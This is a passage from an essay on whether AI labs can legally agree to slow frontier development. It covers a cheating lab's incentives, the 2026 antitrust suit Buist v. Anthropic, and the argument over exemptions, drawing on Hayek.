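They would also need to catch cheats quickly. In the invented industry of five labs, a lab that stays at full speed while the other four slow down sells $98 billion of AI services a year. If the others notice and return to full speed, each lab is back to selling $50 billion. Until then, the cheat gains an extra $48 billion a year, or $4 billion a month, so hiding its training for three months would bring in an extra $12 billion. With good monitoring, staying at full speed would hardly be worthwhile.

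Sloan adds that if people can't choose to slow down, a machine god has already taken over the planet, and "it's called the market". Postone might have agreed. But the labs cite the law, which the market didn't make, as one reason for not agreeing on a pause.

### Four subscribers go to court

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs want three times their losses and a court order against the alleged agreement.

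The plaintiffs allege that the companies made their deal in public, whereas plaintiffs in price-fixing cases usually allege a secret one. Amodei proposed slowing down, Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by AI employees, as well as a working group that they say has met since July.

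The alleged harm is also unusual. The plaintiffs say they are paying the same subscription price for models that will improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They concede that the effect has not yet reached any product.

According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs complain that the companies want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Hayek had a similar worry about collective responsibility, and wrote in his chapter on responsibility that everybody's responsibility is nobody's. But he was describing people who share a concern without any duty to act jointly, and an agreement to pause would create such a duty.

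As of 3 October, the four companies had received the complaint but not yet responded. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is on 23 December. The court had not certified a class, which it must do before the plaintiffs can represent other subscribers.

### Do the labs need permission?

Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

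Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration was hostile to the companies' request, which by then was for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, as the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that labs can hold safety talks without an exemption.

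In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks labs have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. One of the two positions put to them was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles are enough to identify cooperation that is genuine and narrowly tailored.

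How much room antitrust law leaves labs to cooperate probably depends on what they want to do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) lists several kinds of cooperation, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. Labs already do some of this; for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. An agreed pause is legally riskier than a shared accident report, because it could count as restricting output, one of the main things antitrust law exists to prevent.

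Felstead also points out that fear of a lawsuit can deter labs even when they would win. The government has made this worse by leaving labs without guidance. It withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and was still working on replacements in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### A barrier that people made

If the law forbids the labs to agree on a pause, they are unfree to agree, in the ordinary sense that someone will penalise them for it. Even Hayek would call this coercion. Some of the pressure to race that looks like impersonal competition would then come from the law. Hayek would add that a general law, known in advance, does little damage to freedom, and that this one usually protects customers from cartels.

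Hayek's own proposal for such agreements was milder than American law. In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he suggested making all agreements in restraint of trade invalid and unenforceable, without exceptions. Under that rule, nobody could sue the labs merely for agreeing to pause, but no lab could sue another for breaking the agreement, so they would still have to trust one another.

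The labs could still slow down separately, because American courts don't treat similar behaviour by competitors as illegal unless the competitors agreed to it. But *Buist* shows that labs that discuss their plans in public can't be sure a court will treat their decisions as separate. A conditional pledge is especially legally risky, because "we will pause if you do" sounds like an offer, and a rival's matching pledge sounds like an acceptance.

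The risk depends on the likely penalty as well as the chance of losing. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year. They would have lost $1.2 billion, and tripled damages would come to $3.6 billion. Split among four companies with tens of billions in sales, that would be painful but not ruinous. A lab that thinks a pause is necessary to prevent a catastrophe would struggle to explain why it let such a penalty stop it.

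Legislators could remove the barrier, so they share the blame if it prevents a slowdown that the labs sincerely want. Each lab would still be responsible for what it could have done alone. A lab could also address Ferguson's doubts by supporting a law that requires every developer to slow down, without asking for an exemption. It wouldn't need one, because companies can obey such a law without making an agreement with one another.
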